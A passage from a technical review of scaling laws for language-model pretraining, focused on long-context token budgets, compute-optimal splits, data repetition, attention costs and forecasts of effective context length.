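The improvement partly carried over to longer inputs. The researchers took seven checkpoints from the run and trained each on 2.1 billion more tokens in sequences of 131,072 tokens. Checkpoints with more of the earlier long-context training generally did better on RULER at 128,000 tokens. For example, the second-level multi-key score rose from 8 to 25. The multi-query score rose from 26.75 to 36.25, but the checkpoint with two-thirds of the earlier long-context tokens scored higher, at 45.25. Each task had only 100 examples, so some of the fluctuation is noise.

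Gains also remained after fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on 2.1 billion tokens, using three different samples of the data, the average score on four long-context benchmarks generally rose with the long-context budget. When they doubled the fine-tuning, using only one sample, the average was 26.5 for the checkpoint with 8.2 billion long-context tokens, 25.7 for the one with twice as many, and 30.0 for the one with 98.7 billion.

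The models also improved as agents, which search the web or call software tools over many steps. This is weaker evidence about long inputs, because the agents used much less than 32,000 tokens of context. At the end of a task, their context averaged about 7,000 tokens on GAIA, a set of questions that require web search, and about 11,000 on a test of customer support for a telephone company. None of these downstream tests included a model trained on the same number of extra tokens in short sequences, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from training on long sequences.

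### Does the improvement stop?

The small model was still improving at 98.7 billion long-context tokens, or 120 tokens per parameter. Tencent's much larger Hunyuan-A13B seemed to level off between 100 billion and 150 billion tokens, depending on the measure, which is at most about 12 tokens for each parameter it uses at a time.

Different starting points may explain part of this. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Hunyuan-A13B started with a 32,000-token window, whereas the small models had trained only on sequences of 4,096 tokens and so had more to learn. It isn't clear whether D_l should include the tokens used to give Hunyuan-A13B its initial window.

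The two groups also measured different things. Once a model finds the hidden sentence in a needle test, the answer is easy to predict, so perplexity on the answer can approach its minimum early. Similarly, the small model mastered the easiest needle test before its multi-query score began to rise. The Tencent researchers did not report LongPPL, so we cannot check the two-stage law against their run.

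A real plateau would be hard to recognise from the law, because a power law keeps falling, however slowly. A good fit up to 98.7 billion tokens therefore does not establish that the gains continue beyond that point. The predicted gain from the next doubling is also so small that benchmark noise could hide it, so a developer could mistake slow improvement for a plateau, especially with only a few checkpoints.

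The small model's results are also a reason to keep training after the retrieval heads stop changing. The number of these heads rose from 10 to 13 or 14, and the average retrieval score of the original ten levelled off after about 25 billion long-context tokens, but the RULER score kept rising for another 74 billion. The Tencent researchers had recommended using these heads to monitor progress, but in this run they were informative only near the beginning.

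### The same tokens in different architectures

A token budget can also lead to different results in models with different kinds of attention. Four months before the two-stage law, some of the same researchers had fitted a simpler law to several architectures. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, used

log(LongPPL) = a/N^α + b/D^β,

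with separate constants for each architecture. They fitted the same form to ordinary loss. There is only one token count because the models trained on sequences of 16,000 tokens from the beginning, with long and short documents in equal parts.

Qiao and colleagues compared six hybrid designs with a model that used full attention in every layer. A hybrid model alternates full-attention layers, which can use the whole input, with layers that need less computation. In three of the hybrids, the lower-computation layers could use only the previous 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the other three, they were recurrent layers, which compress all earlier text into a fixed-size summary. For the main fits, the researchers trained models with 15 million to 104 million parameters on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

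Ordinary loss was almost the same for all seven designs, but LongPPL differed widely when training was short, and the hybrid with the 2,048-token window did worst. With more training tokens, the designs approached a similar LongPPL. LongPPL also changed much more than loss during training. In the smallest model with one type of recurrent layer, increasing training from 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter lowered loss from 4.37 to 3.94 nats and LongPPL from 91 to 11, a drop of 2.1 nats in log LongPPL.

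To explain why a larger window slows progress, Qiao and colleagues suggest that a 2,048-token window already contains most of the text that helps predict the next token, so the full-attention layers get little practice at looking further back. With a 128-token window, these layers have to find anything more distant, so they learn to retrieve sooner. Consistent with this, the main retrieval head in the hybrid with the largest window hardly began to learn until about 1,500 steps into training, later than in the designs with smaller windows.

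The full-attention layers also handled most of the long-range processing in the finished models. Limiting them to about 2,048 tokens raised LongPPL sharply, while applying roughly the same limit to the more efficient layers made little difference. This explains why the designs could converge, since all of them contain the same kind of full-attention layers.

The convergence is less certain for large models. The equation has no constant term, and the two-stage study later found that equations without one extrapolated poorly. Qiao and colleagues checked their extrapolation to a 477-million-parameter model, but only for two of the seven designs and at no more than 200 tokens per parameter.

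Models with different designs can still differ greatly in long-context performance at a training budget of about 100 billion tokens. The table gives RULER scores at a context length of 16,000 tokens for models with full attention and for hybrids with a 128-token window. In one hybrid, removing the position encoding from the full-attention layers lowered LongPPL substantially but hardly affected ordinary loss.

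| Total parameters | Design | RULER average | Eight needle tasks | Most frequent words | Variable tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 billion | Full attention | 25.1 | 36.0 | 12.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.22 billion | Hybrid | 35.3 | 49.6 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.22 billion | Hybrid, no position encoding in full-attention layers | 44.8 | 67.8 | 14.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.66 billion | Full attention | 47.2 | 67.1 | 40.2 | 3.4 |
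| 0.66 billion | Hybrid | 46.1 | 65.9 | 35.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.66 billion | Hybrid, no position encoding in full-attention layers | 52.9 | 82.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The smaller models have the same size and number of training tokens, but their RULER averages range from 25 to 45, a difference that a forecast from tokens alone would miss. The model in the last row is the best of the six at retrieval and has the highest RULER average, but it almost completely fails to identify the most frequent words in a text, a task on which the ordinary hybrid of the same size scores 35.

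### Predicting the score directly

An alternative is to leave out LongPPL and predict a task score directly, with the length of the prompt as one of the inputs. Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation of this kind:

P = [1 − exp(−A(C/C₀)^α)] × [1 − exp(−B(n/n₀)^β)] × σ(w − n).

P is the score, from 0 to 1. C is training compute, n is the number of tokens in the prompt and w is the model's context window. A, C₀, α, B, n₀ and β are constants fitted to each task. The first factor rises towards 1 as training compute increases, and the second rises towards 1 as the prompt gets longer. The researchers multiplied the factors because a long prompt helps only a model that is good enough to learn from it.

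The last factor penalizes prompts longer than the window. σ is a sigmoid that is close to 1 when the prompt fits and close to 0 when it does not. The paper prints the difference as n − w, which would reverse the penalty with the usual sigmoid, so the formula here uses w − n to match the paper's description. Because n and w are both measured in tokens, the factor drops from 99% to 1% over about ten tokens.

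Montgomery and colleagues fitted the law to 12 models, all versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The original models have context windows of 4,000 tokens, and brief further training on long sequences had extended the others to between 8,000 and 128,000. The tasks were arithmetic, common-sense questions and translation into English. The researchers lengthened the prompts by putting up to 511 worked examples before each question.

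The average errors were small, at 0.010 for arithmetic, 0.037 for common sense and 0.007 for translation, but some of the scores were also small. With the published constants, the law gives Llama 2 7B a maximum score of about 0.13 on arithmetic and 0.14 on translation, however many examples the prompt contains. An error of 0.010 is about 8% of that arithmetic maximum.

The law predicted performance fairly well on prompts longer than those used to fit it. When the researchers fitted it without the results for prompts of more than 10,000 tokens and then predicted those results, the average errors were 0.017, 0.067 and 0.006. For prompts that exceeded the context window, removing the penalty raised the average arithmetic error from 0.014 to 0.104.

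Predictions for other models were less reliable:

| Model | Arithmetic | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | +0.057 | +0.008 | −0.057 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.066 | +0.260 | +0.059 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.069 | +0.051 | +0.017 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +0.024 | −0.099 | −0.054 |
| Llama-2-70B | −0.002 | −0.031 | −0.025 |

A positive number means the model did better than predicted. Gemma-2-2B scored 26 points higher than predicted on common sense. Its arithmetic error was smaller, at 0.066, but still large relative to the predicted score, which the constants limit to about 0.10 for its training compute. The law's predictions were most accurate for Llama-2-70B, which belongs to the same family as the models in the fit. Compute does not reflect training data quality or architecture, and Montgomery and colleagues acknowledge that these can change the constants. They describe the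 test as covering three orders of magnitude in compute, but the largest value is only about 83 times the smallest.

#### What the law can say about long inputs

This law cannot relate long-context performance to a long-context token budget. The 7-billion-parameter model with the 128,000-token window trained on 3.4 billion more tokens than the original, which increased its total compute by less than 0.2%. The first factor is therefore nearly the same for all six versions of the model, and the 12 models in the fit have effectively only two levels of compute. For this reason, Qiu calls it a restricted scaling law.

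The tasks also require little use of a long context. Worked examples show the model what kind of answer to give, and a few are often enough. On common sense and translation, the benefit of further examples soon levelled off. A model could do well on a 100,000-token prompt by using only the last few examples, as long as the rest did not confuse it, which is a different ability from finding a particular fact in that prompt.

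In the researchers' own RULER tests, the 13-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token window scored 82% at 4,000 tokens, 59% at 16,000, 45% at 64,000 and 16% at 128,000. None of the 12 models scored above 74% at 8,000 tokens, so by RULER's pass mark none had an effective length of 8,000 tokens or more.

The equation cannot represent this kind of decline. Inside the window, its predicted score can only rise or stay level as the prompt grows, so a model predicted to pass at one length is also predicted to pass at every greater length up to the end of its window. Its predicted effective length is then the window that the developer entered. To predict effective length, a law would need to replace that fixed cutoff with a decline whose position depends on how many long-context tokens the model trained on.

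## How are training budgets planned with these laws?

Developers usually know how much compute they will have before they decide what to train, because they know how many chips they have and for how long. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a model twice as large can therefore train on only half as much text. Developers use a scaling law for loss to choose the combination of model size and training tokens with the lowest predicted loss.

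### The best split of a compute budget

Take the Chinchilla law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and a budget of C = 6ND operations. Replacing D with C/6N leaves N as the only choice:

L(N) = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a larger model leaves less compute for text. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out. Setting the derivative to zero gives

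αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Since α and β are nearly equal, the best split is the one where limited parameters and limited tokens add about the same amount to the loss. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, both powers are one half, so four times the compute allows twice the parameters and twice the tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2020. They found that the best N grows as C^0.73 and the best D as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. They advised developers to train very large models and stop while the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. The largest models of the next two years fit this advice. GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG had 175 billion, 280 billion and 530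 billion parameters, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between parameters and tokens in three ways. They found the model size with the lowest loss at each level of compute along their training curves, trained models of different sizes on each of nine fixed compute budgets, and solved the equations above with their fitted constants. The exponents for N were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so parameters and tokens should grow at roughly the same rate. They estimated that a model with one billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens and one with 67 billion on 1.5 trillion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates.

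#### One budget, both ways

Gopher took about 5.76 × 10²³ operations. Kaplan and colleagues state their constants in terms of the least compute that could reach a given loss, which requires very small batches, and a run at their recommended batch size takes about twice as much. Half of Gopher's budget is 3,333 petaflop/s-days, for which their formula gives

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × 3,333^0.73 = 485 billion parameters.

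The full budget is then enough to train on 198 billion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, G is 0.12 and the best model has 72 billion parameters and is trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The last column below is the loss under the corrected law.

| Split | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 485 billion | 0.20 trillion | 0.4 | 2.012 |
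| Gopher as trained | 280 billion | 0.30 trillion | 1.1 | 1.999 |
| Chinchilla law, original constants | 40 billion | 2.38 trillion | 59 | 1.978 |
| Chinchilla law, corrected constants | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 18 | 1.974 |

Under the corrected law, a developer using the best split could match the loss in the first row with about 30% of the compute, even though the differences in loss look small.

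This comparison assumes that the Chinchilla law is correct, so a direct test is more convincing. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and did better on 51 of the 57 subjects. This is only one pair of large models, but such a consistent advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

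The last two rows of the table also show that the exact ratio has little effect on loss near the optimum. The original constants give a model little more than half the size of the other, yet the predicted losses differ by only 0.004 nats. This makes the best ratio hard to measure, but it also means a developer can choose a smaller model with only a slight increase in loss.

### Why the 2020 exponent was too high

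Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning-rate schedule. Two later studies tested this explanation and found that other differences mattered more.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point to the embedding table, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of the parameter count N. In Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has 5.7 million parameters in total, and one with 100 million non-embedding parameters has 122 million in total. The count without the table grows 100-fold while the full count grows only 21-fold, so leaving the table out makes the best model size seem to rise much faster with compute.

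To measure the effect, they used the Chinchilla law to simulate training curves for models of the sizes used in 2020, and counted parameters as was done then. The exponent was 0.74 with the original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, for which the exponent was 0.49 when the parameter count included the embedding table and 0.74 when it didn't.

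*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 method and then changed it one step at a time. It used models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and two collections of web text.

| Cumulative change | Exponent for N, RefinedWeb | Exponent for N, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 |
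| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out of the calculation understates compute by about 10% in the larger models and 90% in the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model size. For small models this was at least as long as the compute-optimal run, so they needed extra tokens to finish it. The fixed batch size was also too large for small models, which made only a few hundred updates in a compute-optimal run.

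The starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because it corresponds to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues obtained before adjusting for batch size. This is partly why the two explanations give different weight to the way parameters are counted. Both studies found that the learning-rate schedule has little effect on the best split, although it does affect the loss. Both also found that the high exponent came from problems that are worst in small models, so developers had extrapolated an artefact of small runs to models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

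### Serving costs

The 20-to-1 rule minimises training compute only. After release, a model takes about 2N more operations for every token it reads or writes. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, therefore choose N and D to minimise

6ND + 2NI

for a given loss, where I is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime. The condition for the best split becomes

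αA/N^α = (1 + I/3D) × βB/D^β.

The larger I is, the smaller the best model is. Suppose a developer wants the same loss as the 72-billion-parameter model in the table and expects the new model to serve three times as many tokens as it trains on. The bracket is then 2. With the corrected constants, the best model has 32 billion parameters and trains on 4.1 trillion tokens, or 127 tokens per parameter. Training it takes 39% more compute than training the larger model, but after 12.4 trillion tokens have been served, the total compute for training and serving is 32% lower.

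When expected demand is low, the optimal model size and amount of training text change little. In an example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal model with 7 billion parameters and expects to serve 100 billion tokens. The best choice is to train a model with 6 billion parameters on 18% more text. The developer has to estimate demand before training, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

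The method also relies on the scaling law holding far above 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the loss kept falling across that range. However, laws fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of further training. A developer who plans a run at 1,000 tokens per parameter therefore needs to include some small runs at high ratios when fitting the law.

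Gadre and colleagues found a regularity that helps with this. If M is the number of tokens per parameter and α equals β, the Chinchilla law becomes

L = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η),

where η is α/2 and a and b are constants. Changing M moves the curve of loss against compute up or down but leaves its exponent the same. Their experiments agreed with this for ratios from 20 to 640.

#### Harder to fine-tune

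Very long pretraining can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, which the pretraining loss does not show. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterwards, it was up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions and about 2% worse on science questions, which put it roughly level with a checkpoint trained on half as much text.

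Their explanation is that longer training makes a model's parameters more sensitive to change. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of small models, the models trained on more tokens were damaged more. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of more pretraining.

The evidence for large models is weak. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so their learning rates differed, and the controlled experiments used models with at most 90 million parameters. The researchers saw no such decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with more than 2,300 for OLMo-1B, so the decline could still appear later. A developer can check for it with little extra compute by fine-tuning a few checkpoints during a long run.

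### Repeating text

Longer training needs more text, and good text is limited, so developers train on some of it several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much the repeated tokens are worth. In their law, an effective number of tokens takes the place of D:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. For 100 billion distinct tokens, the law gives the following values:

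| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 billion | 372 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.05 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.49 trillion |

The equivalent number of distinct tokens can never exceed 1.6 trillion. The first few repeats help almost as much as new data. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion distinct tokens.

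Under this law, repeating data can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. Later experiments contradict this. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, from March 2026, reports that loss starts to rise when a model sees the same text too often. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that about a quarter of the runs with repeated data that they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

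*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* allows for this with a penalty that, in its simplest form, is proportional to R × N/U. Repetition then does more harm to large models and small datasets. To test the law, the researchers trained the models that three different laws pick out as best for 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations:

| Law used to choose the split | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
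|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 0.7 billion | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective tokens (2023) | 0.95 billion | 7 | 19.34 |
| Penalty for repetition | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Whether a law helps a developer choose the right run is a more useful test than goodness of fit, because that is what the developer needs it for. The penalty also depends on the training method. Strong weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, reduced it by about 70%.

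Chai and Xiong measured the value of repeated tokens directly, by finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. On average, repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

passes, or 5.5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The threshold hardly depended on model size.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong trace the disagreement to what each study held fixed. With the same text for every model, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, it barely changed. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites a study that fixed the number of training tokens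 per parameter and found that the best number of passes rose slightly with model size.

It is less clear when extra compute stops helping altogether. For 500 million distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong predict the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, beyond which a larger model or more passes would raise it. The tests of the penalty law used the same number of distinct tokens, and perplexity was still falling at nearly eight times that compute. The two groups used different text and training methods, so developers should measure the limit with their own text and methods.

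The order of repetition matters too. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, training on one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next gave a much higher loss than spreading the repeats over the run.

### The cost of long sequences

The rule C = 6ND leaves out most of the work of attention, which is a serious omission for long-context training. Kaplan and colleagues count the operations for one token in the forward pass as

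2N + 2 × layers × n × w,

where n is the sequence length and w is the width of the model. A standard transformer has about 12 × layers × w² parameters outside the embedding table, so the first term is 24 × layers × w². Dividing the second term by the first shows that attention costs n/12w times as much as the parameters. The costs are equal when the sequence is 12 times as long as the model is wide. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute for both terms, so the ratio is the same for training as a whole.

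The count depends on whether it includes operations discarded by causal masking, the rule that a token can use only the tokens before it. For each earlier token, attention takes about 2w operations per layer to calculate a weight and another 2w to add in that token's information. An average token has n/2 tokens before it, which gives the 2nw per layer in the formula. Software that also computes the masked half takes 4nw, so attention takes as many operations as the parameters when n is only 6w. The estimate of n/8w in How To Scale Your Model also includes the masked half, but assumes layers with a third more parameters.

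Chinchilla had 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so this formula gives it 64 billion parameters. The table lists the training compute per token, in billions of operations, for a model of that shape, assuming the software skips the masked half.

| Sequence length | Parameters | Attention | Total | Relative to 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K (4,096) | 387 | 16 | 403 | 1.0 |
| 32K (32,768) | 387 | 129 | 515 | 1.3 |
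| 128K (131,072) | 387 | 515 | 902 | 2.2 |
| 1M (1,048,576) | 387 | 4,123 | 4,510 | 11.2 |

At a context length of 128K tokens, attention takes a third more compute than the parameters do. Suppose the developer trains this model on 1.4 trillion tokens at 4K and then on 100 billion at 128K. The second stage adds 7% to the tokens but 16% to the compute. At 32K, those 100 billion tokens would add 9% to the compute.

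Some developers reduce this compute by changing the attention mechanism. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes continuing to train an existing model with sparse attention, in which a small module scores the earlier tokens and each token attends only to those selected. The formula above overestimates the compute such models need.

### Budgets that developers have disclosed

In 2024, developers differed widely in how much long-context training they did. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that extending Llama 3 405B's context window from 8K to 128K took about 800 billion tokens, roughly 5% of its training total. DeepSeek-V3 used about 126 billion tokens for long-context training, less than 1% of its total, according to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a paper about the format of training text.

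More recent figures come from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the *Megrez2 Technical Report* (2025), the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The long-context column counts every token in the stages with longer sequences.

| Model | Tokens before the long-context stages | Long-context tokens | Long-context share | Final length |
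|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | over 35 trillion | hundreds of billions | under 3% | 32K |
| Megrez2 | 4.5 trillion | over 0.6 trillion | 12% | 32K |
| A.X K1 | 8.7 trillion | 0.6 trillion | 6% | 32K |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 16.6 trillion | 1.75 trillion | 10% | 128K |
| Solar Open 2 | 11 trillion | 0.9 trillion | 8% | 1M |

Developers are extending models to longer contexts, but they have not agreed on what share of training tokens to use for this. A.X K2 was trained on 7.8 trillion tokens at 4K and then extended to 128K, compared with 32K for A.X K1 (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). Liquid AI trained its LFM2.5 models on 2 trillion tokens at 32K and 400 billion at 128K (*In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026). By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, with only 150 billion more for its middle and long-context stages combined (*Operationalising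 the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, 2026).

The same number of tokens can also provide very different training. In Qwen3's long-context stage, 75% of the text was between 16K and 32K tokens long. Megrez2's developers made most of their long sequences by joining samples similar to those of earlier stages, which gives a model much less training in using distant text. About two-thirds of Olmo 3's long-context mixture was ordinary short documents, and its long documents were almost all scientific PDFs. Developers may have to repeat long documents because they are scarce. The studies of repetition above measured ordinary loss, so they are a poor guide to how many times long documents can be repeated safely.

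Long sequences take more compute per token, so a long-context stage's share of training compute is larger than its share of tokens. If a model of Chinchilla's shape trained on Solar Open 2's 0.9 trillion long-context tokens entirely in 1M-token sequences, that stage would take about 92% as much compute as training on 11 trillion tokens in 4K-token sequences. In practice, a developer would avoid much of this compute by using shorter sequences for most of the stage or a form of attention that needs less compute.

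The totals are also far above the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Step 3.5 Flash uses 11 billion parameters for each token, so it trained on nearly 1,700 tokens per active parameter. The Chinchilla ratio does not apply exactly because it came from models that use all their parameters for every token, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. Serving costs are a more likely explanation.

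### Planning a run

A developer can combine these results into a procedure:

1. Tune and train small models. Gadre and colleagues tried 435 configurations at 20 tokens per parameter and kept four that followed the trend of the best runs. The set should include high ratios of tokens to parameters if the final model will have one.
2. Fit the law. Gadre and colleagues needed only five runs to forecast loss, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. These took about 100 hours on a single A100 chip, while a forecast of average task error took about 1,000.
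3. Predict a larger model that was not in the fit, then train it. If the forecast misses, the developer should find out why before extrapolating further.
4. Choose N and D for the full run, allowing for serving costs, the supply of distinct text and the extra compute for long sequences.
5. Use early checkpoints of the full run to update the forecast.

The fifth step is most useful in the long-context stage, where developers have less experience. The constant-rate method from *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* suits this stage because it lets them extend the run at any time.

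#### When to stop

When training Llama 3, Meta moved to the next sequence length once the model's scores on short-context tests had recovered and it passed needle-in-a-haystack tests perfectly at the current length. This is a sensible minimum, but meeting it is poor evidence that more training wouldn't help, because Hunyuan-A13B's RULER score kept rising after its needle-in-a-haystack score had levelled off.

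A better rule is to fit the two-stage law to early checkpoints and continue training while the predicted gain from the next block of tokens is large enough to justify training on it. With the constants from the previous section's worked example, each doubling of the long-context tokens reduces the long-context term by 14%. If the developer decides beforehand that a doubling must lower log(LongPPL) by at least 0.03 nats, the last doubling that meets this threshold starts at about 45 billion tokens.

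The developer can also compare long-context training with more short-context training. The largest model in that study has 36 layers and a width of 1,536, so by Kaplan and colleagues' count, a token at 32K takes about 2.5 times as much compute as one at 4K. Early in the stage, a long-context token improves LongPPL far more than 2.5 short-context tokens do, but by the end it improves it less. The two options give equal improvement for the same compute at about 58 billion long-context tokens.

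This second calculation is better suited to planning the next model than to deciding when to stop training the current one, because all the short-context training in the study came first. It also uses only LongPPL. A developer has good reason to train past the break-even point if scores on the task that matters are still rising at the intended input length. Once those scores have stopped rising for several successive checkpoints, a continued fall in LongPPL is a weak reason to keep training.

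## Do token-based laws help forecast when an ability will arrive?

A developer can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a run with a given number of parameters and training tokens, but the law has no term for time. Forecasting when the best models will have an ability also requires predicting how fast training compute will grow, whether there will be enough suitable text, how much methods will improve, and what developers will do to the models after pretraining.

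Errors in predicting how fast training compute will grow can shift the forecast date more than errors in the scaling law. Suppose a two-step forecast of a task score implies that passing a test will take 100 times the training compute of today's best model. If training compute grows threefold a year, the wait is log 100 / log 3, or 4.2 years. If it grows fivefold a year, the wait is 2.9 years, about 16 months shorter. If the test instead takes 200 times the compute, the wait at threefold growth is less than eight months longer.

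### Epoch AI's context-length trend

The simplest way to forecast when an ability will arrive is to extrapolate past trends. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023 (90% confidence interval 10-fold to 50-fold). It also found that the input length at which top models scored 80% on two tests had risen over 250-fold in nine months.

For the first trend, Epoch AI collected the context window lengths of 123 models, kept those that were among the ten longest at release, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length against date. For the second, it used two tests: questions about stories and an easy version of MRCR with two similar passages. For each model, it fitted a line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length on each test, found the length at which the line reached 80% accuracy, and averaged the results from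 the two tests. Only 30 models had results on both tests, so for the others it estimated the missing result from the relation between the two tests, which was weak (R² = 0.37).

The second trend is very uncertain. The fitted line rises 3,000-fold a year, with an interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. Over the 254 days covered by the data, that is about 260-fold, with an interval of roughly 40-fold to 980-fold. The 260-fold increase is probably the source of the published figure. Comparing the best lengths directly gives a smaller increase of 128-fold, from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025. Without the last model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the increase would be only 21-fold. That model's figure is also partly an extrapolation, because the story questions stop at 192,000 tokens. On the eight-passage version of MRCR, the model scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

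Measuring progress in tokens also makes it look more dramatic than it does in scores. If a model's score is S(n) = a − b log₂ n, its effective length at 80% is

n₈₀ = 2^((a − 80)/b).

A 128-fold increase is seven doublings. If a model loses three points each time the input doubles, a 21-point improvement at every length would produce that increase. This is fast progress for nine months, but much less surprising than "128-fold" sounds.

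As of early December 2026, Epoch AI's published data ended in June 2025. Later models suggest that the two trends have diverged. At 30-fold a year, a window of one million tokens would have grown to about 160 million 18 months later, but leading models still have windows of about a million. Cost may be one reason. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind decided not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a ten-million-token window because it was too expensive to run.

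Effective context length has kept rising. On eight-passage MRCR, the longest input with a score above 80% rose from about 8,000 tokens in June 2025 to at least 512,000 with GPT-6 Astra in autumn 2026. That is at least a 64-fold increase in about 15 months, although different organisations ran the two tests. Growth at this rate can't continue for long unless context windows grow too.

### How much could training tokens explain?

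Total training tokens grew far too slowly to explain the 2024–2025 rise in effective length. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on over 35 trillion, a little more than twice as many. For that increase to raise effective length 128-fold, effective length would have to grow as roughly the sixth power of D. The formula of Cagnetta and colleagues doesn't forecast effective length itself, but it gives a power of one half for the usable range if δ is 1, so the same increase in tokens would extend that range by only about 50%.

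The number of long-context training tokens may have grown much faster than the total. Google has not published these counts for Gemini, so outsiders cannot rule out a large contribution from long-context tokens.

Models that share the same pretraining give better evidence. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 on the same base model, so both have the same number of pretraining tokens. In Epoch AI's data, the effective length is 175 tokens for V3 and 4,886 for R1, a 28-fold difference. DeepSeek had trained R1 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The estimates are rough, but the difference is too large to dismiss as noise.

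OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Pachocki published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). The table combines Epoch AI's effective lengths with approximate losses and scores on a general capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists from Anthropic's reply.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Effective length at 80% |
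|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 6,746 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 19,614 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 125,941 |
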